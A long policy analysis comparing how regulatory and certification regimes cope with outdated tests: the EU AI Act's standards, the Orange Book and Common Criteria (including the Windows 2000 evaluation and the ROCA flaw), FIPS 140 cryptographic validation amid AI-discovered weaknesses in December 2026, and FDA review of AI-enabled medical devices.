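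The wording on development seems to support the Commission's case, though that case would be weaker if the models involved were not yet on the market. The underlying difficulty is that product law mostly applies once a company puts something on sale. This is early enough for a product like a toaster, which poses little risk to outsiders while it is being tested, but an AI model could break into other companies' systems before it is released.

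### Whether broad requirements age well

Defenders of the EU's approach argue that a law should state lasting goals and leave the technical detail to standards, which experts can revise without new legislation. The Act partly supports this argument. Its requirement of "appropriate" accuracy can apply to a chatbot as well as a classifier, while New York's rules contain formulas that can't be applied to a written summary. The Code's detailed provisions also don't prescribe particular benchmarks, so AI companies can change their tests without waiting for an amendment.

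The AI Act's broadly worded high-risk requirements have lasted five years on paper, but no company has yet had to meet them, so their survival is weaker evidence for broad wording than it seems. Nobody knows how well a requirement for an "appropriate" level of accuracy will work in a dispute. Another broad concept in the Act, "intended purpose", has aged badly. It was part of the Act's basic structure, so a new standard couldn't fix the problem and legislators had to write a new chapter.

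The late standards show that broad requirements don't spare legislators from amending the law either. Companies couldn't tell what compliance involved, so legislators had to postpone the requirements for the listed uses by sixteen months. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when standards are late, but those weren't ready.

The Code took about nine months to draft, while the first harmonised standard came more than three years after the Commission first requested one. The Code was easier to write because it covers a few large developers and lets them choose the tests. A standard on accuracy has to specify what thousands of companies, many of them small, should measure. The standards committee also began work before the law was final. Later editions of the standards may come faster, so the delay is stronger evidence about the time needed to set up a regime than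 the time needed to update one.

The Omnibus includes one measure to plan for new technology, which now requires outside certifiers to apply for approval by type of AI. There are separate codes for machine learning on structured data, for images and for generative systems, among others, and the Commission can add codes as technology changes. A certifier approved only for structured data needs further approval to assess chatbots. The last code covers "other emerging AI technologies", including agents. An authority that approves a certifier under this code will have to judge the certifier's competence in testing systems for which JTC 21 may not have written any tests.

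## Security certification from the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

Certifiers of secure computers had to deal with outdated tests decades before assessors of AI systems did. In 1983 the US Defense Department published the Orange Book, a set of criteria designed for a single machine with many users, and soon had to apply it to networks. The later Common Criteria is still in use, though governments have kept its catalogue of requirements and replaced many of the tests built on it.

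### The Orange Book

The department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after its cover, addressed a military problem. Many people shared one computer, some of its files were secret, and not everyone had clearance to read them. The revised edition, which the Department of Defense (1985) made mandatory for its own evaluations, sorted systems into seven classes:

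| Class | Name | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | None (for systems that fail the other classes) |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users can restrict access to their files |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | Individual accountability and a log of security events |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | Labels such as "secret", with rules that users can't override |
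| B2 | Structured protection | A formal security model and a search for hidden ways to leak data |
| B3 | Security domains | A security core small enough to analyse and test thoroughly |
| A1 | Verified design | Formal verification of the design |

Suppose an officer owns a secret file. On a C2 system, the officer can share it with anyone. On a B1 system, a user without secret clearance cannot read it, even if the officer wants to share it.

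The required features were those of a general-purpose operating system, which controls every user's access to every file on the machine. The department acknowledged that evaluators might have to "interpret" these features for other systems, such as communications processors. It expected the assurance requirements, which covered the evidence that the features worked, to apply to all systems without special interpretation.

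### Stretching the classes to networks and databases

On a network, two machines can each follow the rules and still leak a secret. Suppose machine X sends a file labelled "secret" to machine Y, which can't interpret X's labels and treats the file as unclassified, so Y's users can read it. X checked that Y was an authorised recipient and Y applied its own rules correctly, so an evaluator who tested each machine alone would find no fault.

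The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Network Interpretation* (1987) extended the Orange Book's classes to networks. Evaluators could treat a network as one large computer whose security core was spread over several machines. The center planned to use the document for at least a year, gain experience from several evaluations and collect feedback. A database interpretation followed in 1991. Databases needed one because an operating system may treat a personnel database as a single file, while the database software controls who can read each record. Chokhani (1992) still listed database evaluations among the center's future plans, nine years after the Orange Book first appeared.

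The interpretations didn't solve the problem of combining products. The *Trusted Network Interpretation Environments Guideline* left the question of how to build a trusted system from evaluated components to later publications. *Turning Multiple Evaluated Products Into Trusted Systems*, a technical report also from the NCSC, acknowledged that a combination of products "composes a totally new security environment". A network of two B2 products was therefore not automatically B2, and each combination needed its own analysis.

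The classes also tied features to assurance. A firewall, which filters traffic between networks, has little use for file ownership rules. But a firewall maker who wanted its design examined as closely as a B2 system's would have had to meet B2's feature requirements too. European governments separated features from assurance in their own criteria. Windows NT's European rating, E3/F-C2, combined a level of scrutiny (E3) with a set of features (F-C2, modelled on the Orange Book's C2).

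American officials took the same approach. The draft *Federal Criteria for Information Technology Security* (1992), from the American standards institute (NIST) and the National Security Agency (NSA), devoted its first volume to writing "protection profiles", sets of requirements for a particular type of product. The American, Canadian and European efforts then merged into the Common Criteria, which became the international standard ISO/IEC 15408 in 1999.

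### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

The Common Criteria's catalogue consists largely of sentences with blanks. One requires a product to detect a certain number of failed logins and then take a certain action. A firewall maker might fill in "five" and "lock the account for ten minutes", and an evaluator could then test this by entering five wrong passwords. The same sentence can also apply to a phone or a database.

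The evaluation has these steps:

1. The maker defines the Target of Evaluation, which is the exact product, version and configuration under test. It may be only part of what customers buy.
2. The maker writes a Security Target, which lists the threats the product resists, the assumptions about its surroundings and the requirements it claims to meet. The maker can choose these itself or adopt a Protection Profile, a reusable set for one type of product.
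3. An accredited private laboratory, which the maker pays, compares the evidence with the claims, runs tests and looks for vulnerabilities. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) calls the bodies that oversee these laboratories "meta-evaluators".
4. A government body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. In the United States this is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which NIST and the NSA founded in 1997.

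The Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) sets how closely the laboratory looks. Rycombe Consulting lists the official names, and the last column gives the main additions as they stood around 2000:

| Level | Name | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Tests against the specification and manuals |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | High-level design and the developer's own test results |
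| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller testing and checks on how the developer works |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Detailed design and a sample of the source code |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | All the security-relevant source code |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | Resistance to highly capable attackers |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Mathematical proofs about the design |

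A higher evaluation assurance level (EAL) gives more confidence that a product meets its claims, but the claims can be weak. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro imagines a customer who needs software that paints the screen black. A program that reliably paints it red could earn EAL4 and still be useless to that customer.

In October 1998 the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Britain agreed to recognise each other's certificates up to EAL4. By February 2006 the arrangement had 22 members, according to *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by the US Government Accountability Office. A maker could therefore pay for one evaluation and sell the product to governments in all 22 countries.

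### Windows 2000 in a benign environment

Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002, more than two and a half years after it went on sale. The evaluation took three years and cost Microsoft millions of dollars, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002).

NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) describes how the laboratory, SAIC, installed the operating system in five configurations and ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on each. SAIC also wrote tests for areas that Microsoft's suite had covered poorly or missed.

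The claim was narrower. Microsoft had adopted the Information Systems Security Organization's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), whose name and approach recall the Orange Book's C2. The validation report lists its assumptions:

- The system operates in "a relatively benign environment", where every user has authorisation for the most sensitive information on it.
- Administrators are competent and not malicious.
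- Every machine on the network follows the same security rules under a single management.
- Only authorised people can physically reach the machines.

An office computer connected to the internet doesn't meet the network condition. The profile also excludes determined attacks by hostile, well-funded people. Shapiro translates this as advice not to connect Windows 2000 to the internet or run email on it. That goes a little too far, because the validation report expects users to try to get round the controls. One of Shapiro's correspondents pointed out that the profile describes the risk in its environment as "moderate". Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, replied that the word was a form of "grade inflation", meant to keep assurance from looking impossibly hard.

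Shapiro understated what EAL4 involved by writing that evaluators didn't have to examine the software at all. The level required them to read a sample of the source code. Microsoft's press release (2002) overstated the work by telling customers that the laboratory did "rigorous and exhaustive testing at the source-code level", which a sample can't provide. A customer who read only the press release would have had little reason to look up the evaluation's assumptions.

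The certificate covered Windows 2000 with its third service pack and one extra patch. In July 2003 Microsoft fixed a flaw in one of the system's network services, and a month later the Blaster worm spread through machines that lacked the fix. Installing the fix protected a machine from the worm, but the machine then no longer ran the exact version that SAIC had tested. SAIC had checked that Microsoft had a procedure for fixing flaws, which gave customers some reason to trust later patches, but no laboratory had tested the patched system.

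### Cost, delay and unmeasured benefits

According to a NIAP official quoted in Shostack's *Common Criteria*, an EAL2 evaluation cost $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months, while an EAL4 evaluation cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years.

Suppose a company releases a new version every January and each evaluation takes 18 months. The certificate for the first version arrives in July of the following year, when the second version has been on sale for six months. Six months later the third version comes out. Government buyers who need a certificate are always at least one version behind.

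In GAO's survey, 10 of the 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products said the products on NIAP's list weren't the latest versions, and 7 said the list lacked products they needed. A company could pay for a new evaluation of each version or ask NIAP to validate only the changes.

Still, 15 of the 18 agencies reported benefits, such as help in choosing products. NIAP officials told GAO that evaluators found flaws in nearly every product and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. But a maker could instead remove a flawed feature from the Target of Evaluation and leave the flaw in the product. The laboratories' confidentiality agreements had kept NIAP from collecting data on flaws and fixes, so GAO couldn't establish how effective the programme was. The lack of data matters because the informal estimates conflict. Shostack, drawing on the other NIAP official's figures,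 put the chance of finding a flaw at 30%.

### The ROCA flaw in certified chips

Smart cards, such as electronic passports and bank cards, usually go through much deeper evaluations than office software. In 2017 researchers announced a serious flaw, ROCA, in a code library that the German manufacturer Infineon supplied with its security chips, many of which had high-level certificates.

The library generated keys for RSA, a method of encryption and digital signature. RSA is secure only if nobody can work out the two secret prime numbers behind a public key. To save time, Infineon's library built each prime p from a formula:

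p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

M is a fixed product of small primes (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on), and only k and a are random. "Mod" means the remainder after division. If M were just 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, a prime larger than 7 could normally leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but the library's primes would leave only 12. The real M was far larger and ruled out a much greater share of primes, so an attacker could recover the private key from the public key at a realistic cost for some common key lengths.

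A laboratory that checked whether the library's numbers were prime would have found nothing wrong. Laboratories keep their methods and results confidential, so outsiders can't tell how closely the evaluators examined key generation. The evaluators could have tested for this pattern with existing mathematics, so their task hadn't become obsolete. They either didn't look for it or didn't recognise the danger.

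Certificates also proved to be a poor way to trace the affected products. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, reconstructed the case of Estonia's electronic identity cards. An Austrian company warned EU members in June 2017, but the warning named two products from another supplier and did not mention Infineon. Estonia's government learned only in early September that its cards were vulnerable, shortly before local elections in which citizens could use them to vote online.

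Following the references from the two named products would have led to two certified chips, and then to more than a hundred certificates that mentioned those chips. The Estonian card wasn't among them, because it used a different certified chip with the same library. When Janovsky and colleagues started from the library, their software linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 others that referred to those 16. The 119 were candidates to check, because a reference doesn't always mean that one product contains the other.

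### Flaws across thousands of certificates

ROCA is a single case, but Janovsky and colleagues also examined 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates. They matched the product names to records in the US National Vulnerability Database. In a manual check of 100 matched certificates, 89% of the matches were correct.

They found known vulnerabilities in 362 products, or 7% of the total. This is a lower bound because the software could match only 684 certificates to the database. Among those 684, the share is 53%, which is probably too high as a general estimate, since products often get a database record because someone has found a flaw in them.

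About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification, and 41% before it. Some of the products certified after a vulnerability became public may already have contained the patch, but the certificates usually don't record whether they did. In one case, the maker used a certificate update to fix three flaws that were already public when the product was first certified three years earlier.

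A product's assurance level was almost uncorrelated with its number of vulnerabilities (−0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1). Products with higher levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities (−0.28). Janovsky and colleagues call correlations of this size strong, though −0.28 is modest by most standards. They left out smart cards, whose makers rarely report flaws to the database, so the results don't cover the products that get the deepest evaluations.

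The correlation doesn't show that deeper evaluation prevents severe flaws, because companies may seek high levels mainly for simple products, which are easier to secure than an operating system. But the correlation is some evidence against Shapiro's view that the levels measure only paperwork, because severity was slightly more strongly associated with the requirements for test coverage and vulnerability analysis than with the overall level.

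### The American move to profiles with fixed tests

In January 2009, NIAP still accepted evaluations in which a product's maker chose all the requirements. That June, Carothers (2009) reported in *New NIAP Strategy on the Horizon* that NIAP would abolish its protection profiles for "medium robustness", a middle grade of security. Common Criteria's *Archived Protection Profiles* shows that many of them, including those for firewalls and routers, expired on 1 October 2009. The profile behind the Windows 2000 certificate expired on 9 December, according to sec-certs' *Controlled Access Protection Profile, Version 1.d*.

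The change took several years. Forum Systems' *EAL Certification is Dead* dates it to October 2009, while Black Box, another vendor, says that NIAP stopped accepting level-based evaluations in 2013. The archive is consistent with a gradual transition, since NIAP kept some older EAL2 profiles until 2011 and published replacements over the following years. Many of the new profiles had no assurance level. Others had EAL1, the lowest, which indicates little about the specific tests they contained.

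Each new profile specifies what the laboratory must test. For a device that makes encrypted connections, it might require the evaluator to present an expired certificate and confirm that the device refuses to connect. Two competent laboratories should get the same result. The product must also meet the profile exactly, so its maker can't drop a requirement that the product fails.

A maker could still try to avoid a requirement by leaving part of the product out of the evaluation. *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality*, by the testing laboratory atsec, describes NIAP's response. For instance, if a product can connect to wireless networks, NIAP may ask why the maker hasn't claimed the profile module for wireless clients.

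Because each profile covers one type of product, NIAP can replace it without changing the others. The archive lists five versions of its profile for mobile phones, issued between October 2013 and April 2021. The first lasted less than six months. *US NIAP Overview* (Rolf, 2025) reports that NIAP had 52 profiles and completed 81 evaluations in the 2024 financial year. NIAP was also adding encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers to its profiles, and relied on a separate programme's certificates for cryptographic algorithms.

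The reform removed most of the deeper analysis. The NSA also withdrew its profile for high-security separation kernels, small software cores that isolate programs from each other. It cited cost, complexity and the difficulty of keeping the assurance up to date on complex commercial computers.

### The 2014 arrangement, EUCC and Britain's departure

The members of the international arrangement adopted a new text on 2 July 2014 and ratified it that September. They now fully recognise an evaluation up to EAL4 only if it follows a collaborative Protection Profile, which experts from several countries write together. They recognise other evaluations only up to EAL2. Under the arrangement, the United States therefore recognises a French EAL5 certificate for a smart card only up to EAL2.

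European governments had a separate agreement that recognised much higher levels for smart cards and similar devices. The European Union has since replaced the national schemes under that agreement with a common one, EUCC. The European Commission adopted EUCC on 31 January 2024 as Implementing Regulation 2024/482, and it has applied in full since 27 February 2025.

EUCC uses the Common Criteria's catalogue but issues certificates at two levels, "substantial" and "high", depending on how capable an attacker the evaluators simulate. The certificates normally last up to five years. To deal with the conflict between patches and certificates, EUCC lets a maker release an urgent fix immediately and have the laboratory examine it afterwards, if the laboratory has already evaluated the maker's patching procedure.

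Britain, which helped found the recognition arrangement, stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019. Rolf's slides list it among 17 countries that accept certificates without issuing them; another 16 do both. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre set out a different approach, principles-based assurance, in 2021. The maker or evaluator starts with a broad principle, breaks it down into claims about the product, and supports each claim with an argument and evidence.

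Under the principle that a product should protect its updates, a router maker might claim that its router installs only software with the company's digital signature. The evidence could include the design, a test with a forged update, and records of who can use the signing key. If the company adopts a new signature method, the principle and the claim still apply, but the evidence has to change. In 2025 the centre launched a programme of private test facilities that use this approach. Assessors need more judgment than they do with a NIAP profile, so two assessors may disagree about whether the evidence is good enough.

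### Repeatable tests against deeper analysis

American buyers gained results they can compare. Two firewalls that meet the same profile have passed the same tests, whereas two EAL4 firewalls in 2005 might have had quite different Security Targets. Evaluations also became more predictable, and NIAP's *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* promises companies greater speed and lower cost. (NIAP is promoting its own programme here and gives no figures.)

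A fixed list of tests works best against known problems. An evaluator who follows the list has little reason or time to look for new kinds of flaws in the source code. European smart card evaluators do more to look for such flaws. German profiles for electronic identity documents typically require EAL4 with additions, including the highest grade of vulnerability analysis, in which experts use considerable time and equipment to attack the card.

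The deeper method suits smart cards. A card holds valuable keys and may be in criminals' hands. Its software is much smaller than an operating system and changes less often, so a laboratory has time to study it before the next version appears. ROCA shows that a long, expert examination can still miss a fatal flaw, though a short list of tests would probably have missed it too unless the people who wrote it already knew about the pattern.

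The American choice seems right for network equipment that is updated often, because a basic check of the current version is worth more to a buyer than a deep analysis of last year's. Applying the same policy to passports would have been a mistake.

### Why the Common Criteria survived

The catalogue made reform easier. After 2009 NIAP could replace its profiles while keeping the standard, the laboratories and the international arrangement, whereas evaluators of networks in 1987 had to fit their work into classes written for a shared computer. The Common Criteria catalogue has also been revised, most recently in 2022, but much less often than NIAP has replaced its phone profile.

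Procurement rules gave companies a reason to take part. From July 2002, American agencies could generally buy commercial security products for national security systems only if they had passed an approved evaluation. NIAP's list grew from about 20 products in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006. A 2013 revision of the policy required compliance with NIAP's own programme, which guaranteed a market for its new profiles. Jackson (2007), in *The Common Criteria*, reports the argument that a company won't seek evaluation if the cost outweighs the benefit. Without the purchasing rules, many companies would probably have decided that it did. In Europe, rules for passports and electronic signatures create a similar demand for certified chips.

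But purchasing rules supported the Orange Book too. The Defense Department required its use, and NTISSC's *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* extended a minimum protection requirement to other federal agencies and their contractors. The government still abandoned the Orange Book's classes. A mandate can keep companies submitting products for testing, but officials can attach it to new criteria when the old ones stop working.

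The mandates therefore seem to explain most of the regime's survival, and separating the catalogue from the profiles let it adapt without starting again. But NIAP did not always use that freedom promptly. It could have replaced the profile for a benign, centrally managed network at any time, but kept it on its list from 1999 to 2009, while the profile's users connected their computers to the internet.

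## Validation of cryptographic modules

NIAP relies on a separate programme's certificates for the encryption inside the products it evaluates. The United States and Canada jointly run that programme under a standard called FIPS 140. Its officials assume that encryption methods will weaken and announce, often years in advance, when agencies must stop using a method or buying a product. This has worked well when methods weakened slowly. But in December 2026, two AI companies disclosed weaknesses that no schedule covered.

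### What the laboratories test

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data, signs it and manages the secret keys. It can be a chip, a software library or a complete device. At the end of November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* included Apple's encryption library, Samsung storage drives and a Pitney Bowes security device for postage.

An accredited independent laboratory tests the module. Officials from NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then review the results and issue the certificate. Over 1,000 modules have active certificates, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. A US federal agency that has to encrypt data must use a validated module, because NIST regards unvalidated encryption as providing no protection.

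The programme keeps three questions apart:

- Is the algorithm (the mathematical method) secure? The laboratory doesn't test this. Cryptographers try to break published algorithms, and NIST approves ones that have survived.
- Does the product carry out the algorithm correctly? The tester feeds it inputs and compares its answers with known ones. For example, the algorithm SHA-256 turns any file into a 256-bit fingerprint, and the fingerprint of the text "abc" must begin with ba7816bf.
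- Does the module protect its keys? The laboratory checks, among other things, who can operate the module, whether it tests itself and whether it erases keys properly.

Modules can reach one of four security levels. According to *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2021), a Level 3 module should be very likely to detect and respond to physical tampering, and a Level 4 module should be safe to use in a place with no physical protection.

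Algorithm tests have their own certificate, which a company can get much sooner than a module certificate. Geomys, which develops a module for the Go programming language, reported in its *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) that version 1.26.0 had an algorithm certificate while version 1.0.0 was still waiting for its module certificate.

This separation makes it easier to deal with a weakened algorithm. Software that computes a broken algorithm correctly will still pass the algorithm test, so a better test wouldn't help. NIST instead changes the algorithm's official status, which can affect every module that uses the algorithm.

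### How NIST retires an algorithm

NIST's *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, or SP 800-131A, uses four main statuses:

- Acceptable: agencies may use the algorithm.
- Deprecated: they may use it but must accept some risk.
- Disallowed: they may no longer use it to protect data.
- Legacy use: they may use it only on data that it already protects, for instance to decrypt an old file.

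An algorithm's status can depend on its use, as SHA-1's does. SHA-1, an older relative of SHA-256, produces a 160-bit fingerprint of a file. A digital signature covers a file's fingerprint, so a fraudster who creates two contracts with the same fingerprint can get someone to sign one and then attach the signature to the other. Finding such a pair (a collision) by brute force takes about 2^80 attempts. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published a method that needed about 2^69, roughly 2,000 times fewer.

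| Date | What happened to SHA-1 |
|---|---|
| 2006 | NIST urges a rapid move to the SHA-2 family for signatures |
| 2011 | NIST deprecates SHA-1 for new signatures |
| End of 2013 | NIST disallows it for new signatures, with a few exceptions |
| 2017 | Researchers publish the first actual collision |
| 2022 | NIST sets an end date for all other protective uses |
| 31 December 2030 | Last day on which agencies may protect data with it |

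NIST gave companies eight years to submit updated modules, and after 2030 the US government won't buy modules that still use SHA-1. A draft revision of *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024) would retire the 224-bit hash functions on the same date. Nobody has broken these functions, but they offer less than the 128 bits of security that NIST wants by then.

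### Expiry and the historical list

A module's certificate normally stays on the active list for five years. It then moves to the historical list, and agencies may keep the module in existing systems but not put it in new ones. If officials revoke a certificate, agencies must stop using the module.

Retiring an algorithm can end a certificate's active status early. Companies had until 31 December 2023 to submit modules that encrypted with Triple DES, an old algorithm. NIST scheduled modules certified for this use under FIPS 140-3, the newest edition of the standard, to move to the historical list on 1 January 2024. Modules certified under the previous edition, FIPS 140-2, stayed active, so an active certificate didn't guarantee that agencies could still use every algorithm on it.

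On 1 July 2022, as scheduled, NIST retired cryptographic modules that used outdated methods of key agreement, the process by which two computers establish a shared secret key. The consultancy Coalfire's *FedRAMP CSPs face new challenge* reported that a significant number of certificates had lapsed, leaving cloud services out of compliance with federal rules.

A new edition of the standard also ends old certificates. NIST began accepting modules under FIPS 140-3 in September 2020 and stopped accepting new ones under FIPS 140-2 in April 2022. Under the schedule in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to the historical list on 22 September 2026. A module certified in September 2024 would have had two active years instead of five.

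NIST acknowledged that the new edition made few major technical changes, so these modules were hardly less secure on 22 September than the day before. A fixed date is crude in this way, but companies had at least six years' notice, and nobody had to argue about when each certificate had become too old.

### The validation queue and unpatched products

NIST publishes each module's current stage but doesn't seem to publish an average waiting time. The sec-certs project, which found the flaws in Common Criteria products, saves copies of NIST's list. Its *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Amazon security chip shows that the chip spent at least 377 days in the queue up to June 2026, including 329 before review began. The project also recorded at least 341 days for an Intel module, including 250 before review. Neither total includes the laboratory's testing.

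The queue made it risky to fix a product. As with Windows 2000, a patched product was no longer the certified version. According to SafeLogic's *FedRAMP 20x Makes Cryptography Compliance Process Easier*, a supplier might patch a critical flaw in a day, but revalidating the module could take another two years. The customer had to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate. (SafeLogic sells validated modules, so it has an interest in making the process look difficult.)

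FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for federal agencies, changed its policy in 2025. When a provider can't have a module that is both validated and patched, FedRAMP now generally prefers the patched one. Bouncy Castle (2025), which develops a widely used encryption library, responded by offering patches that leave the cryptographic functions of its validated modules unchanged. In October 2026, FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) clarified that an algorithm added by an update still needs validation.

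NIST admitted to a "significant backlog" in 2020. In June 2024 it began issuing interim certificates, which last two years, for modules that companies had submitted before January 2024. The backlog appears to have shrunk since. Of the 181 modules in process on 30 November 2026, only 13 were marked as waiting for a review. Nine of these had been waiting for less than five weeks. The other four had been waiting since 2025, but NIST doesn't start a review until the laboratory has paid a fee, so NIST may not have caused the delay.

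### The planned move to post-quantum algorithms

The largest retirement so far is that of the public-key methods, such as RSA, that secure most internet connections. A powerful enough quantum computer could break them. In August 2024, NIST published its first three standards for post-quantum algorithms, which run on ordinary computers but are designed to resist quantum attacks.

Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Otto adds that an executive order moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030, and that Google aims to finish its own switch in 2029. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030.

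### The announcements of December 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how researchers had used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and to improve an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither result affected a system in use.

On 30 November Anthropic published research on two of the new post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto reports that the research weakens the mathematics behind them but gives no practical way to break them. Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run.

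Two days later the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to immediately accelerate the switch to post-quantum algorithms. It gave a different reason, which was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. It also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. In a statement with two other US agencies, it added that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

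Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery on 3 December. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new, valid and separate from the research on post-quantum standards (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The centre kept its timetable and said the deadlines "aren't optional".

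On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies brought forward their own switch, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

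Nobody has publicly named the affected algorithms, and none of these announcements withdrew a certificate. Secrecy probably makes attacks harder, but it also keeps buyers from knowing whether a certified module relies on one of the weak algorithms.

### Slow declines and sudden discoveries

Retiring an algorithm on a schedule works best when experts can foresee that it will weaken. NIST banned SHA-1 for most new signatures more than three years before anyone published a collision. Setting the date years ahead also lets companies plan their products around it.

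The schedule helps only if a replacement algorithm is available. SHA-2 already existed when Wang and co-workers published their attack. The post-quantum standards were also ready in December 2026, although NIST had developed them because of quantum computers, not AI. In a July post that Willison (2026) quoted, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at finding such weaknesses. The same discovery in 2015 would have left agencies with no approved post-quantum standard to adopt.

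A sudden discovery is harder to handle because every replacement must be validated. Suppose a company adds a post-quantum algorithm to its module on 1 January 2027 and the laboratory needs four months to test it. If the module then waits as long as Amazon's chip did, the certificate arrives in May 2028, more than ten months after Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch. Until then, an agency must choose between a certified module that may be weak and a stronger one that officially counts as no protection.

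The shorter queue of late 2026 would reduce the delay, unless hundreds of companies submit post-quantum modules at once. Officials could also issue interim certificates again, this time to modules that have passed the algorithm tests but not yet the full review. Issuing them seems a reasonable risk when the alternative is to keep using an algorithm with a known weakness.

### Why algorithms are easier to replace than tests of behaviour

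SHA-256, like SHA-1, takes a file and returns a fingerprint, so a developer can often replace SHA-1 with SHA-256 and leave the rest of the program nearly unchanged. Tests for SHA-256 are also easy to write because each input has one correct output. A new fairness test for the lender's chatbot, by contrast, needs new messages, a new way to classify replies and someone to decide what counts as discouragement.

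Cryptographers can also compare the strength of different algorithms by estimating how much work an attack would take. Assessors of chatbots have no such common measure, so they cannot easily show that a new test is at least as demanding as the old one.

Failures are also often easier to prove in cryptography. Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can check a full attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys. Subtler results, such as the one on AES, take more expert work to check. By contrast, if the chatbot's fairness test misses a kind of biased advice, the assessor gets a good result, with no sign that anything is wrong.

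Replacing an algorithm can be slow and expensive. An ML-DSA signature takes up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type, so some devices may lack the memory or processing power to use it. The NSA is especially worried about the signatures that devices use to check their own built-in software, because some devices can't change that algorithm after purchase. Owners of those devices may have to replace the hardware.

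## Medical device software at the US Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical devices of moderate or high risk before companies can sell them in the United States. As with cryptographic modules, a device that changes after its review is no longer the one the reviewers examined. To deal with this for software, the FDA tried assessing companies instead of their products, but gave this up after a five-year pilot. It also approves some changes in advance, which suits classifiers but is harder to apply to generative models. In August 2026, the FDA asked the public how it should evaluate devices that use generative AI.

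### Risk classes and routes to market

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress has excluded some software from this definition, including administrative tools, wellness apps, and certain programs that advise clinicians and let them check the basis for the advice.

The law sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most Class I devices need no review before sale. For the others, the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) describes three routes:

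- A 510(k) notification, named after a section of the law, is for a low- or moderate-risk device that resembles one already legally on the market. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one, which is called the predicate.
- A De Novo request is for a low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate. If the FDA grants it, the agency sets controls for the new type of device, and later devices can use the first one as their predicate.
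- Premarket approval is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence.

To judge substantial equivalence, reviewers compare a new device's intended use, technology and performance with those of its predicate, so they don't need an absolute standard for each type of product. This makes the 510(k) route flexible, but small differences can add up. If each new device misses one more case in a hundred than its predicate, and reviewers accept that as equivalent, the fifth device after the original misses five more cases in a hundred than the original did.

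The categories can also become very broad. The FDA regulates UpDoc, an app that tells people with diabetes how much insulin to take, as a "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", and its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists the app under anesthesiology.

### Frozen models and frequent updates

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A maker generally needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA's review of UpDoc took 85 days, from 29 September to 23 December 2025, long enough for a company that updates its software weekly to finish twelve more versions.

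Most small bug fixes don't need a new review. But retraining an AI model can change all its parameters at once, so the maker can't easily argue that the effect on patients will be minor.

Companies mostly avoided the problem by freezing their models before review. As of November 2024, the FDA had never authorised a device with an "unlocked" AI model, one that keeps learning in use. Frozen models fitted the old system well. The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by November 2025 and more than 1,500 by September 2026, most of them through the 510(k) route.

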